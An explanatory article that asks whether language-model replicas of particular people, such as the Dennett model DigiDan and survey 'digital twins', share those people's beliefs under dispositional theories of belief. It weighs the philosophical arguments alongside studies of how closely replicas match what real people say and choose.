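# Dispositional theories of belief and language-model replicas of people

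## What is the argument that a replica shares a person's beliefs?

Dispositional theories of belief hold that to believe something is to be ready to act, speak and react as a believer would. Someone who believes that it is raining, for example, tends to take an umbrella, to answer "yes" when a housemate asks, and to feel surprise at a dry pavement. Philosophers defended versions of this idea as early as the 1930s. A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words come next, and engineers can now make one that answers questions much as a particular person would. We will call such a model a verbal replica of that person. If believing is a matter of how one would respond, and the replica would respond as the person does, then the replica seems to believe what the person believes. We will call this argument the replica inference.

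### Belief and disposition

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as people's beliefs that they have heads or that there is a mug on the desk. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that "I believe that" often signals either faith or hesitation in everyday speech, but the philosophical term implies neither.

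The object of a belief is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so an English speaker and a German speaker can believe the same thing even if neither speaks the other's language. Philosophers use the letter *p* to stand for any proposition.

Suppose Mara believes that the old bridge in her town is unsafe. She says so, avoids crossing it, and feels uneasy when she has to. She also infers that the bus route over it should change. All this remains true of her while she is asleep or thinking about lunch. Philosophers call this enduring state a standing belief, or sometimes a "dispositional belief". They call it an occurrent belief when the danger comes to her mind, as it might when the bus goes by. The replica inference concerns standing beliefs. A philosopher can accept that Mara has a standing belief without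 accepting a dispositional theory, since one who thinks of beliefs as items in a mental store can say that the item stays there while she sleeps.

A disposition is a property of responding in a certain way if certain conditions arise. A fragile glass breaks if struck, and it is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Something can also keep a disposition while failing to respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the example of a glass inside packing material, which most philosophers would still call fragile although the packing would protect it from a blow. Similarly, Mara may politely say nothing about the bridge at dinner with the engineer who maintains it, but her belief about the bridge hasn't changed.

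### What the main theories claim

According to dispositionalism, to believe a proposition is to have the pattern of dispositions typical of people who believe it. On this view, Mara's belief is her tendency to warn people, go the long way round, feel uneasy and so on, whatever happens inside her head to produce it.

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs attributed to it by the best interpretation of its behavior as roughly rational. If Mara takes detours to avoid a bridge, an observer can make sense of them and predict the next one by assuming that she believes the bridge is unsafe and wants to stay alive. According to interpretationism, she has that belief because attributing it to her helps explain and predict her behavior.

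Representationalism holds that believing a proposition requires an internal representation that has that content and plays the right causal role in the believer's thinking. On this view, Mara's detours are effects of her belief and good evidence that she has it, as a fever is evidence of an infection.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defines superficialism as the view that observable or experienced patterns, not deeper architecture, settle what someone believes. The argument that a replica shares a person's beliefs depends on some form of superficialism. This is a minority position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of the representationalist picture.

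A strong intuition supports the minority view, though. The same encyclopedia entry describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien of unknown constitution who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. Nobody knows what is inside his head, but it still seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Schwitzgebel also gives a more extreme example, a being made of solid balsa wood. On a purely behavioral theory, this being has beliefs if it would always outwardly act and react just as a believer does. He concedes that such a being is presumably physically impossible, but he uses it to show what the theory counts as relevant.

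A verbal replica is like Rudolfo in that its insides are very unlike a human brain, which does not matter to a superficialist. But Rudolfo files tax returns and goes to games, while the replica only produces text. Much of the later argument depends on this difference in behavior.

### How a language model comes to speak as one person

A language model is first trained on text by a great many writers, so it starts out with no particular voice. Developers have two main ways of making it imitate one person. The first is fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on that person's own words to shift its predictions toward what that person would write. *Can chatbots preserve our relationships with the dead* describes chatbots fine-tuned on a dead person's emails, phone messages and social media posts. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022), in *How far can we get in creating a digital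 replica*, report how they fine-tuned a model, DigiDan, on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, which they cut into passages of at most about 750 words and ran through the training four times. The second way is to leave the model unchanged and put information about the person in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), researchers gave one of Google's Gemini models each participant's interview transcript and personality scales, then had it respond to advertisements in that participant's place. Turchin and Sitelew (2024), in *Sideloading*, use a book-length prompt of facts about the person and correct it repeatedly with the person's help. Developers often combine the two methods. Strasser and her colleagues, for example, also put excerpts from real interviews before their questions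 to show the fine-tuned model what sort of answer they wanted.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a "digital twin" by its task, which is to answer new questions as the person would. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on Mara's letters and succeeds completely, so that the replica says everything she would say, both about the bridge and about matters her letters never mention. No existing system is known to do this, but assuming complete success keeps the philosophical question separate from the engineering one.

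### The inference, step by step

With *p* standing for the proposition that the old bridge is unsafe, the replica inference runs as follows.

1. To believe *p* is to have certain dispositions, the ones typical of people who believe *p*.
2. Mara has those dispositions, and the replica has the dispositions that Mara has.
3. So the replica believes *p*.

The cluster of dispositions in step 1 is what Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, calls the dispositional stereotype for *p*.

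Anyone who accepts step 1 gives up the familiar reply that the replica behaves like a believer but does not *really* believe. Step 1 rules out that distinction because it is a claim about what believing is. Schwitzgebel writes "There is nothing more to it" of a person who has the whole pattern robustly, across a wide variety of situations.

The argument is valid only if "dispositions" covers the same things in both premises, and a quick version of it fails this condition. Let *D* be the set of dispositions that step 1 requires and *M* the set that the replica shares with Mara. The conclusion follows if *M* contains *D*, or enough of *D*, since no sensible dispositionalist requires every disposition. Mara and the replica both say that the bridge is unsafe. Mara also avoids crossing it and feels uneasy, but the replica has no way to cross or refrain, and nobody has shown that it feels anything.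 The replica shares at least the verbal part of her inference about the bus route, since it will say that the route should change when asked what the town council should do. Whether *M* contains enough of *D* therefore depends on how much a theory includes in *D* and how closely the replica matches Mara.

### How close a match

The weakest claim of match is that the replica gives Mara's answers to a sample of questions. Experimenters can measure this, but a good score may show little about Mara in particular. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of how well models reproduce people's answers to personality questionnaires, found that low average error is not by itself evidence that a model has captured the individual. In many of the tested configurations, the model's answers stayed close to what is typical of people in general or to the model's own defaults. Similarly, if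 nearly everyone in town distrusts the bridge, a model that gives the typical answer will match Mara's answer to the bridge question even if it has never processed her letters.

A much stronger claim is that the replica matches all of Mara's verbal dispositions, meaning her dispositions to produce words in response to words. These include how she would answer questions that nobody will ever ask her, such as what she would say to an engineer with a fresh inspection report, or what odds she would quote if a neighbor proposed a bet on the bridge lasting the winter. A long run of correct answers is evidence for this claim, just as a long run of broken glasses is evidence that the next glass will break, but no finite list of answers can establish it. The supposition about Mara's replica is that it matches her in this stronger sense.

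A match in all behavior is stronger still, because it includes what Mara does with her body. A text-only system cannot have it, though a robot might. Schwitzgebel argues that for a behaviorist, who counts only outward behavior, a purely text-based model could believe if linguistic dispositions are sufficient, but never if belief requires dispositions to bodily action in the world we share. His own theory, phenomenal dispositionalism, requires more than behavior, because it also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences. A robot that matched everything Mara does, including her refusal to set foot on the bridge, might still feel no unease.

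### Where the objections fall

Representationalists reject step 1. They can grant that the replica says everything Mara would say and still deny that it believes *p*, because they take dispositions to be only signs of belief, which something without the right internal representation might also show. Interpretationists stay closer to the argument but define belief differently in step 1. On their view, the replica shares Mara's belief if attributing that belief to it makes the best sense of what it does, but another description, such as "it is predicting Mara", might make better sense.

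More of the objections apply to step 2. One is the empirical objection that existing replicas may not match the people they model very well, even in words. Another is that even if the words match, they are too small a part of the pattern, since action and feeling are missing.

The remaining objection to step 2 is that the replica's words are a pretence, like an actor's lines. An actor who plays Mara says every night for a month that the bridge is unsafe, and drives home over it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the view that language models are best thought of as actors or authors that simulate characters. The literature on dispositions has an example with the same structure. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but a man nearby hates the noise it makes when struck and will tear it apart if he hears it. The dish would therefore break if struck, but because of the man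 and not because it is fragile. Philosophers call the man a mimicker of fragility. On this objection, the replica's training mimics belief in the same way, since it produces the right words without the disposition that a sincere speaker has. Some philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, answer that a dish near such a man *is* disposed to break when struck. A defender of the replica could say something similar about a model and its training.

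The argument is valid if its terms keep the same meaning throughout, so a critic who accepts both premises has to question the terms in the conclusion. One such term is "the replica". A single trained model can carry on thousands of conversations at once, and it is not obvious which thing is supposed to have the beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, and he credits it with "quasi-beliefs". The critic could also question *p*. Mara piloted ships past that bridge, and the replica has only text about it, so the same sentence may not express the same proposition for both of them.

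### Two senses of "share"

Sharing a belief can mean just believing the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines propositions partly as "the sharable objects of the attitudes", and strangers often share beliefs in this sense. Mara and the neighbor who has never spoken to her both believe that the bridge is unsafe, but that doesn't make them the same person.

People who build replicas sometimes hope for more than shared beliefs. Turchin and Sitelew present their book-length prompts as a technology for immortality, which suggests that the person might in some way continue in the model. That would require sameness of mind, but the conclusion of the replica inference is only that the replica believes *p*, which would be true of the neighbor as well. This section concerns only shared belief in this first sense. A person can also remain the same while her beliefs change.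 If Mara reads a reassuring inspection report tomorrow and changes her mind, she will be the same person but no longer believe that the bridge is unsafe, while a replica that nobody has updated will go on saying that it is.

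## How closely do existing replicas match what a person would say?

The example stipulates that Mara's replica gives every answer she would give. Researchers have tested real replicas by asking people to distinguish a replica's words from the person's own, and by comparing its survey answers with the person's. The match so far is partial. It is closest on opinions similar to those the person has already expressed, and much weaker on new subjects and on choices with money at stake.

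### The Dennett experiment

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports the main test of DigiDan, the replica of Daniel Dennett. In March 2022 the team fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model, on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles, about two million words in all. They asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, God and free will, and he wrote answers of 40 to 122 words. DigiDan then answered each question four times. The team discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offense, but did not select for quality.

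Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer to each question from a set of five. They were right 51% of the time, which is better than the 20% expected from random guessing but below the 80% or more that the team had predicted. The 302 readers of Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog who took the same test did about as well, at 48%. Another 98 people, most with no training in philosophy, tried to pick out the answer of an "actual human philosopher" and scored 24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

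The 51% figure somewhat overstates how well DigiDan did, because DigiDan gave four answers to every question and an expert who preferred the best of them to Dennett's counted as fooled. When the experts rated each answer from 1, "not at all like what Dennett might say", to 5, "exactly like", Dennett's averaged 3.73 and DigiDan's 2.34. On the other hand, the experts had an accidental clue on the two questions they found easiest, since Dennett called the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor "Dave" and "Jerry" and DigiDan did not.

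A replica that only recited stored sentences couldn't show what Dennett would say about anything new, so the team looked for copying. A plagiarism checker marked no passage as similar to the training texts. The team also searched DigiDan's 3,240 words directly and found 21 strings of six or more words that also occur in Dennett's works, mostly stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question". But DigiDan reused Dennett's five-word phrases at a slightly higher rate than Dennett did in his new answers.

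The experts gave their lowest ratings, 1.20 each, to two DigiDan answers. One called consciousness "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". The other said that you can't treat a dog badly, and then said in the next sentence that you can. The lay participants rated the answer about consciousness 3.59, higher than their average for Dennett's real answers. The answer sounded like philosophy to them, and only people who knew Dennett's views could tell that it wasn't his.

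One question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven of the 25 experts chose a DigiDan answer saying that some existing robots already have beliefs. Only five chose Dennett's own answer, which denied beliefs to today's smart machines, and eight chose another DigiDan answer. The most popular answer fits the work that made Dennett famous better than his 2022 reply does. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) describes a replica as a snapshot or average of a person's output over time, and an average can sound more like someone than that person does on a given day. But step 2 of the replica inference concerns what the person would say, and the replica's most popular answer to this question did not match what Dennett said when the team asked him.

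Dennett's answer to the free-will question included a plain yes, but only one of DigiDan's four answers said yes. Another distinguished kinds of freedom without saying whether we have them. A third mentioned "the illusion of free will" and said that a book Dennett had published in 2003 would come out the following year. The fourth was a complaint that most people don't want any freedom worth having. In an earlier trial, Strasser and colleagues asked a version of the replica four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have conscious experience. Two answers leaned toward yes and two toward no. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it has some tendency to give each of several answers. If only one answer in four affirms a proposition, the model's disposition to affirm it is weak, even if the person's is firm. The team themselves deny that DigiDan holds Dennett's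 opinions.

### From single answers to conversation

The experts in Schwitzgebel and colleagues' experiment read isolated paragraphs and could not reply to them. The team stress that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge who knows what to ask exchanges messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. They assume that in conversation the experts would have reliably picked out Dennett, partly because DigiDan could take in only about 1,500 words at a time and had no memory beyond that.

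This matters because much of what people are disposed to say depends on what has already been said in the conversation. When Mara says that the bridge is unsafe, a neighbor can ask how she knows, whether she would let a child cross it, or what would change her mind, and each answer can lead to more questions. Ten questions with paragraph-long answers test only the start of such an exchange.

*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) defines the degree of match as 1 minus the judge's advantage, |2*a* − 1|, where *a* is the share of two-way choices that the judge gets right. The match is 1 when the judge can only guess (*a* = 0.5) and 0 when the judge is always right. The score depends on the judge and the test procedure as well as the replica, so two speakers whom no judge can tell apart after one exchange may be distinguishable after ten. The philosophical argument assumes the limiting case,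 a replica that could not be told apart from Mara in a conversation of any length. Brunet adds that a good replica should have the same range of possible responses as the person, with the same probabilities, even if it doesn't produce the exact words the person would have produced. This is a fair description of having someone's verbal dispositions.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested a replica in live conversation. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a personality profile, an autobiography and relevant extracts from ten years of the lead author's private messages. Twenty of the author's friends each chatted for up to ten minutes with both the author and the replica, and 13 correctly identified the author. That gives a match of 0.7 on Brunet's scale, but with so few games the result is consistent both with guessing and with judges who are right four times in five.

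The game is also easy to pass. When humans played every role, judges could tell a friend from a second friend imitating the first in only 17 of 30 games. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask personal questions. An imitator can pass this ten-minute game without acquiring the friend's opinions.

The replica's mistakes are more informative than its score. Friends noticed that it used too many emojis and repeated the same phrases. One called the other player incompetent, got no reply, and remarked that the real author "would've pushed back". The replica also did not engage when New Orleans came up, though the friends had held a bachelor party there. A tendency to object to insults and a readiness to talk about a shared trip are both verbal dispositions, and the replica lacked them on these occasions. The researchers had told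 the model to stay on topic, which may be partly to blame.

How well a replica does also depends on who is judging. For *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several replicas of one volunteer from a small open model and about ten years of messages. Seven friends and five strangers ranked the replicas' answers to 60 prompts alongside the volunteer's own. The strangers ranked one replica's answers above the real ones, while the friends chose the real ones most often. Passing as a particular person is harder than passing as human, which is what *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) tested.

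Guo and colleagues also found that a replica can match a person's style without matching their opinions. Fine-tuning captured the volunteer's way of chatting, but looking up old messages helped more on questions of opinion. When asked to choose between big cities and small ones, the volunteer chose big cities, but the replica that relied on fine-tuning alone replied that both have their appeal. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) fine-tuned models on the complete works of acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the models' imitations to those of trained human writers 62% of the time, but they were judging style, so the result is little evidence that the models reproduced the authors' convictions.

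### Predicting one person's answers

Survey studies do not test conversation, but they cover hundreds of people and have a clear standard of comparison. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and had them fill in the General Social Survey, a widely used questionnaire on American life and attitudes. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives each person's interview and survey answers, then answers questions that the researchers held back. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later. People's answers vary somewhat over two weeks, so their own consistency is a fairer benchmark for the model than perfect accuracy.

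In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 people 500 questions and repeated 88 of them in a final round. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the resulting replicas were 71.7% accurate. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same participants to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part.

| Study | People | Measure | Replica | Prediction without personal information | Person's own repeat |
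|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 1,052 | Same option chosen | 72.8% | 59.3% (most common answer) | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues | 2,058 | Closeness on the answer scale | 71.7% | not reported | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | 1,784 | Closeness on the answer scale | 74.8% | 73.4% (same model, told nothing) | not measured |

Closeness is 1 minus the distance between two answers as a fraction of the scale's length. On a scale from 1 to 7, a replica that answers 6 where the person answered 5 scores 83%. The measure is lenient, since random answers scored 63% in the new studies.

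The first two replicas reach 92% and 88% of people's own consistency, but much of that score requires no knowledge of the person. On the General Social Survey, giving everyone the most common answer scores 59.3%. The replicas improve on this substantially, closing about two thirds of the gap between that score and the participants' own consistency. In the new studies, however, the replicas beat a model that knew nothing about the person by only 1.4 points, and did no better than a model given 14 demographic facts. Peng and colleagues also checked, question by question, whether people who gave higher answers had replicas that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 would be perfect.

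Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measure how much of the individual such replicas miss. They divide each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular leaning on this question + noise

Suppose the town rates the bridge's safety at 4 out of 10 on average, and Mara rates it at 2. If she rates everything half a point lower than other people and there is no noise, the remaining 1.5 points are her particular leaning about the bridge. A replica can score well by predicting the town's average and still miss that leaning entirely.

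In the data from Toubia and colleagues, people's stable departures from the average were mostly particular leanings, which accounted for about 8.5 times as much variation as general tendencies. The replicas recovered about a tenth of the variation in these leanings. The participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%, so the replicas missed much that could be recovered. They still missed most of it when given richer descriptions of the person or built on different models, and the two models fine-tuned on human answers did worse than their original versions.

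The results on the General Social Survey are probably better partly because the model is newer and partly because of the subject matter. Ahn and colleagues found that replicas recovered about a quarter of people's particular leanings on ten questions about public policy, and less than 1% on 29 other questions. Park and colleagues report that their interviews contained the answer to roughly one in ten of the scored survey questions and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. The evidence for step 2 is therefore strongest when the proposition is closely related to things the person has already said. Mara's replica might predict her views on the bridge well if her letters discuss it, but predict her views on the new ferry badly.

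Even a replica that reached 79.5% on the survey would not necessarily have the person's verbal dispositions. The answers people change after two weeks may often be about matters they hardly care about, but a replica with the same error rate could be wrong about their firmest convictions.

Surveys also leave out most of what people would say in response to new evidence. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared simulated changes of view with those of matched human participants. Some of the models ended with stances that differed significantly from the participants' own. Knowing a person's initial stance was critical to accuracy. A replica that agrees with Mara about the bridge today may still react to the inspection report differently than she would.

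### What people said and what they did

Park and colleagues also compared their replicas with the participants' choices in five economic games with money at stake, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the replicas given both interviews and survey answers missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and the participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. So the kind of information that improved predictions of people's survey answers did not improve predictions of their choices in the games.

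The replicas' success in matching people's opinions did not extend to matching their choices. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values translate into behavior under different incentives. The model may also have contributed to the mismatch, since its choices were closer to the most profitable ones than the participants' choices were.

Other researchers use records of everyday behavior. *OPeRA* (2025) is a dataset of real online shopping sessions that includes each shopper's actions and the reasons the shopper gave at the time. Researchers use it to test whether a model can predict a specific person's next action. *Customer-R1* (2025) describes a model trained on these records to make these predictions. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can predict what the shopper will do.

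## What must a replica be disposed to do, on a dispositional theory?

Existing replicas only partly match the people they imitate, and whether that is enough depends on which dispositions belief requires. Dispositionalists disagree about this, so even Mara's imaginary replica, whose words match hers perfectly, counts as believing that the bridge is unsafe only on some versions of the theory.

### Belief as a tendency to act

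In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) treats "know" and "believe" as words for two sorts of disposition. Knowing is a capacity to get something right, whereas believing is a tendency. Saying that someone tends to do something means that they probably will, so "Fido tends to howl when the moon shines" means more than that Fido might howl.

The distinction is useful for language models because a model can produce almost any sentence. With a suitable prompt, the model behind Mara's replica could write that the bridge is perfectly safe, but Mara could also say so if somebody paid her. Her belief shows in what she regularly says when the bridge comes up, and the same standard applies to the replica.

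Ryle's main example is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater says so, agrees when others say so, objects when they deny it and draws conclusions from it. The skater also keeps to the edge, shudders, and imagines falling in. Ryle's list includes feelings and imagination as well as behavior, although he has a reputation as a behaviorist. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* therefore claims him, "perhaps a bit optimistically", as the first advocate of phenomenal dispositionalism.

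Later dispositionalists looked for a general formula to replace such lists. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes two such formulas. Ruth Barcan Marcus wrote in 1990 that someone believes a state of affairs obtains if they are disposed to act as if it did, given their desires, needs and circumstances. Robert Stalnaker gave a more exact definition in 1984, on which someone believes *p* if they are disposed to do what would tend to satisfy their desires, whatever those are, if *p* and their other beliefs were true. He similarly defines desire as a disposition to do what would bring about the desired thing if one's beliefs were true.

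Suppose Mara wants to reach the market alive. If the bridge is unsafe, taking the long way round will satisfy that desire, so doing so fits the belief that the bridge is unsafe. A stunt driver who wants danger might share her belief and drive straight onto the bridge. Stalnaker's formula covers both people because it doesn't specify a particular action. This answers an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Roderick Chisholm in 1957. Chisholm pointed out that people with the same belief behave differently if their other beliefs and desires differ, so no list of behavior can define a belief by itself.

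Under this formula, nobody can say what a replica believes without saying what it wants. If it wants to keep people safe, telling a driver to avoid the bridge would serve that desire if the bridge were unsafe, so its words fit Mara's belief. If it wants to say whatever Mara would say, the same words serve that desire even if the bridge is sound, so they fit a belief about Mara instead. If it wants nothing, it has no beliefs under the formula.

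Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to "language agents", which are programs that combine a language model with written records of observations, goals and plans. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, was given a description that included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that agents like this have beliefs and desires on any viable theory of Stalnaker's general type. Their argument does not carry over directly to a replica that only answers questions, because its answers serve no project of its own. It would apply more easily if engineers gave Mara's replica a memory and a goal, such as getting the council to close the bridge.

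### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) returns to something like Ryle's list, but makes matching it a matter of degree. A stereotype, in his sense, is a cluster of properties that people associate with a thing. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes and four legs, though a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. People associate the belief that there is beer in the fridge with saying that there is, going to the fridge when one wants a beer, being surprised to find none, and concluding that the fridge isn't empty. To have this belief is to match the cluster "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects".

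Schwitzgebel sorts the dispositions associated with a belief into three kinds. Behavioral dispositions are dispositions to speak and act. Phenomenal dispositions are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise or a silent thought. Cognitive dispositions are dispositions to enter other mental states, for example by drawing a conclusion or forming an intention. Nobody could list all the dispositions associated with any belief, but people can extend the list when they need to, even for an unusual belief such as that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard.

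No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. Even inwardly assenting to a sentence is not enough, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't understand. How good a match has to be also depends on why someone is asking. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has learned that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but is unsure whether Pilgrims were refugees or warriors. A teacher setting a quiz on dates might say that the child believes it, while a teacher discussing European settlement might not. A reporter who wants to know what Mara would tell the council might reasonably say that her replica believes the bridge is unsafe, but an engineer deciding whether to let the replica steer a car would need to know more.

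Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. A hot-tempered person gets angry at small provocations and is slow to cool off, and being hot-tempered is just having dispositions like these. Something in the person's brain produces them, but someone with a different brain and the same dispositions would be just as hot-tempered. Schwitzgebel draws the same conclusion about belief, and adds that a believer's causal history does not matter either, except where the dispositions themselves depend on it. So on his view, the replica could believe the bridge is unsafe even if it says so only because engineers trained it on Mara's letters. Many people hold opinions only because their parents did, and those opinions are still beliefs.

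### The "all else equal" clause

The dispositions in a stereotype hold only if all else is equal. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* gives the example of Joe, who knows there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer any to a thirsty guest. Schwitzgebel calls this an excused deviation, and it does not count against Joe's believing that there is beer in the fridge. If Joe denied having beer when he was neither lying nor confused about the question, the deviation would be unexcused. It would also suggest that he would deviate from the stereotype in other ways, such as by going out to buy beer.

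There is no rule for telling the two apart. Schwitzgebel suggests considering how far the deviation is likely to spread and how much it matters, as people do with other generalizations. For example, it is still true that traffic in Los Angeles slows at five o'clock on weekdays, even if it doesn't slow on a holiday.

Physical incapacity is one of the standard excuses for not acting on a belief. If Mara became paralyzed, she would still believe that the bridge is unsafe, though she could no longer walk the long way round. The excuse works for her because the rest of the pattern is still there. She would feel uneasy if someone wheeled her onto the bridge, and she would avoid it again if she recovered. A defender of the replica might argue that its lack of a body excuses it too, but nobody knows what the replica would do if that obstacle were removed. If engineers connected it to the controls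 of a car and it drove onto the bridge, its lack of a body would not have been a valid excuse.

### In-between belief

Sometimes a person has a substantial part of the stereotype and lacks another substantial part, without an excuse. Schwitzgebel's example is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. At lunch with a friend, she sincerely denies that he does. When her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is suspicious, and in some moods she would admit to her therapist that he smokes. She is confident on both kinds of occasion, but of opposite things, so she is not simply unsure, as she might be about the outcome of an election. Schwitzgebel holds that she neither quite believes that her son smokes nor quite fails to believe it. Once someone has described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

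Moore and Botterill (2023) dispute this treatment in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, using another of Schwitzgebel's cases. Ben, a commuter, reads that a bridge on his route has closed. He complains to his wife and plans a detour, but the next morning he sets off toward the bridge as usual. They suggest that Ben has stored the new belief but, still half asleep, has failed to access it. If they are right, Ben does believe that the bridge is closed, and the dispositionalist's description leaves out the explanation for his mixed behavior.

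A replica's dispositions are mixed in a different way from Geraldine's or Ben's. What it says is consistent, but it lacks, or may lack, whole categories of disposition. The closest human parallel on Schwitzgebel's list of familiar deviations from the stereotype is a driver who turns into her driveway at exactly the right moment but couldn't say when she turns the wheel. Her case is the reverse of the replica's, since she has the practical part of the stereotype but lacks the verbal part.

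### How Mara's replica scores

Mara's replica has all of her verbal dispositions but none of her bodily ones, and nobody has shown that it has any phenomenal dispositions. If it did have experiences, they would have to fit the belief. Schwitzgebel points out that people would hesitate to ascribe a belief to someone whose words and actions fit it but who inwardly felt the opposite, or inwardly heard only a trumpet.

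Inference is harder to assess. Once Mara has concluded that the bus route should change, she goes on believing it. The replica will say the same, but if it keeps no record of its conversations, it has to reach the conclusion again each time. This matters less to a dispositionalist than it may seem to, because believing that the route should change is largely a matter of being ready to say so and to act on it, and the replica is always ready to say so. New information is a greater problem. If someone tells Mara today that one lane has closed, she will take it into account tomorrow, but a replica without memory will not. A replica could match all her verbal dispositions over time only if it could remember what people told it.

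The different versions of the theory then give these results:

| What the theory counts | Result for Mara's replica |
|---|---|
| Assent to *p* when someone asks, which is a disposition that traditional versions often cite | It believes *p* |
| Speech and bodily action | It does not believe *p*, or has only part of the pattern |
| Action that would satisfy one's desires if *p* were true (Stalnaker) | The answer depends on what, if anything, it wants |
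| Speech, action, experience and inference (Schwitzgebel) | It is at best an in-between case if it has no experiences |
| A disposition to feel conviction | It does not believe *p* unless it can feel conviction |

The last row gives Declan Smithies's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it. His view excludes behavior, so a perfect match in words would matter only as evidence of what the replica feels.

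Philosophers disagree most about whether belief requires dispositions to have conscious experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if an advanced alien species made contact, people could know that the aliens had beliefs without being sure they were conscious. They also object that Schwitzgebel has given no argument for preferring his view to one that counts behavior and inference but leaves experience out. In his later article on superficialism, Schwitzgebel gives the practical reason that people ascribe beliefs partly because they care what others feel. Someone who asks what a friend thinks of her new boyfriend wants to know about the friend's private reactions as well as her remarks. He does not regard this reason as decisive, though, and says he has no strong objection to a practical defense of a purely behavioral theory. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that ordinary practice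 gives some support for ascribing beliefs to language models if belief is a metaphysically undemanding state, but recommends more caution about ascribing consciousness to them.

### Belief with the question of consciousness left open

Schwitzgebel expects the dispute about machine consciousness to last a long time, and people will need a way to talk about what AI systems are likely to say and do in the meantime. He therefore introduces the term belief*, pronounced "belief-star". A system has a belief* if it has the right behavioral dispositions, together with inferential dispositions that can be described in terms of behavior. He gives five conditions for saying that a language model believes* *p*:

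1. It consistently affirms *p*, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about *p* directly.
2. It frequently affirms *p* when *p* is relevant to something else it is writing about.
3. It rarely denies *p* or writes as if it did not know, and rarely denies what plainly follows from *p* and its other beliefs*.
4. When *p* and its other beliefs* plainly imply some further proposition that matters to what it is writing, it commonly states that proposition or becomes ready to.
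5. All this is fairly stable unless someone presents new evidence against *p*.

The conditions are deliberately vague, and a system need only meet them well enough for the purpose at hand. Schwitzgebel's examples of failure date from March 2025. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes eggs to waffles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, answered iron, then counted along the row and ended with cobalt, which is correct. Newer models have since replaced both, so the examples illustrate how a system can fail the conditions but provide little evidence about current systems. Even then, he found models very stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

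Mara's replica believes* that the bridge is unsafe, because Mara meets the conditions and the replica says whatever she would. It says that the bridge is unsafe when a neighbor asks, and it also mentions the bridge if the neighbor asks only for the quickest way to the station. It does not say the next day that it doesn't know whether the bridge is safe, and it infers that a school bus should not cross. The stability condition allows the replica to change its answer in response to an inspection report, if Mara would, but not because the neighbor words the question differently or asks it five times.

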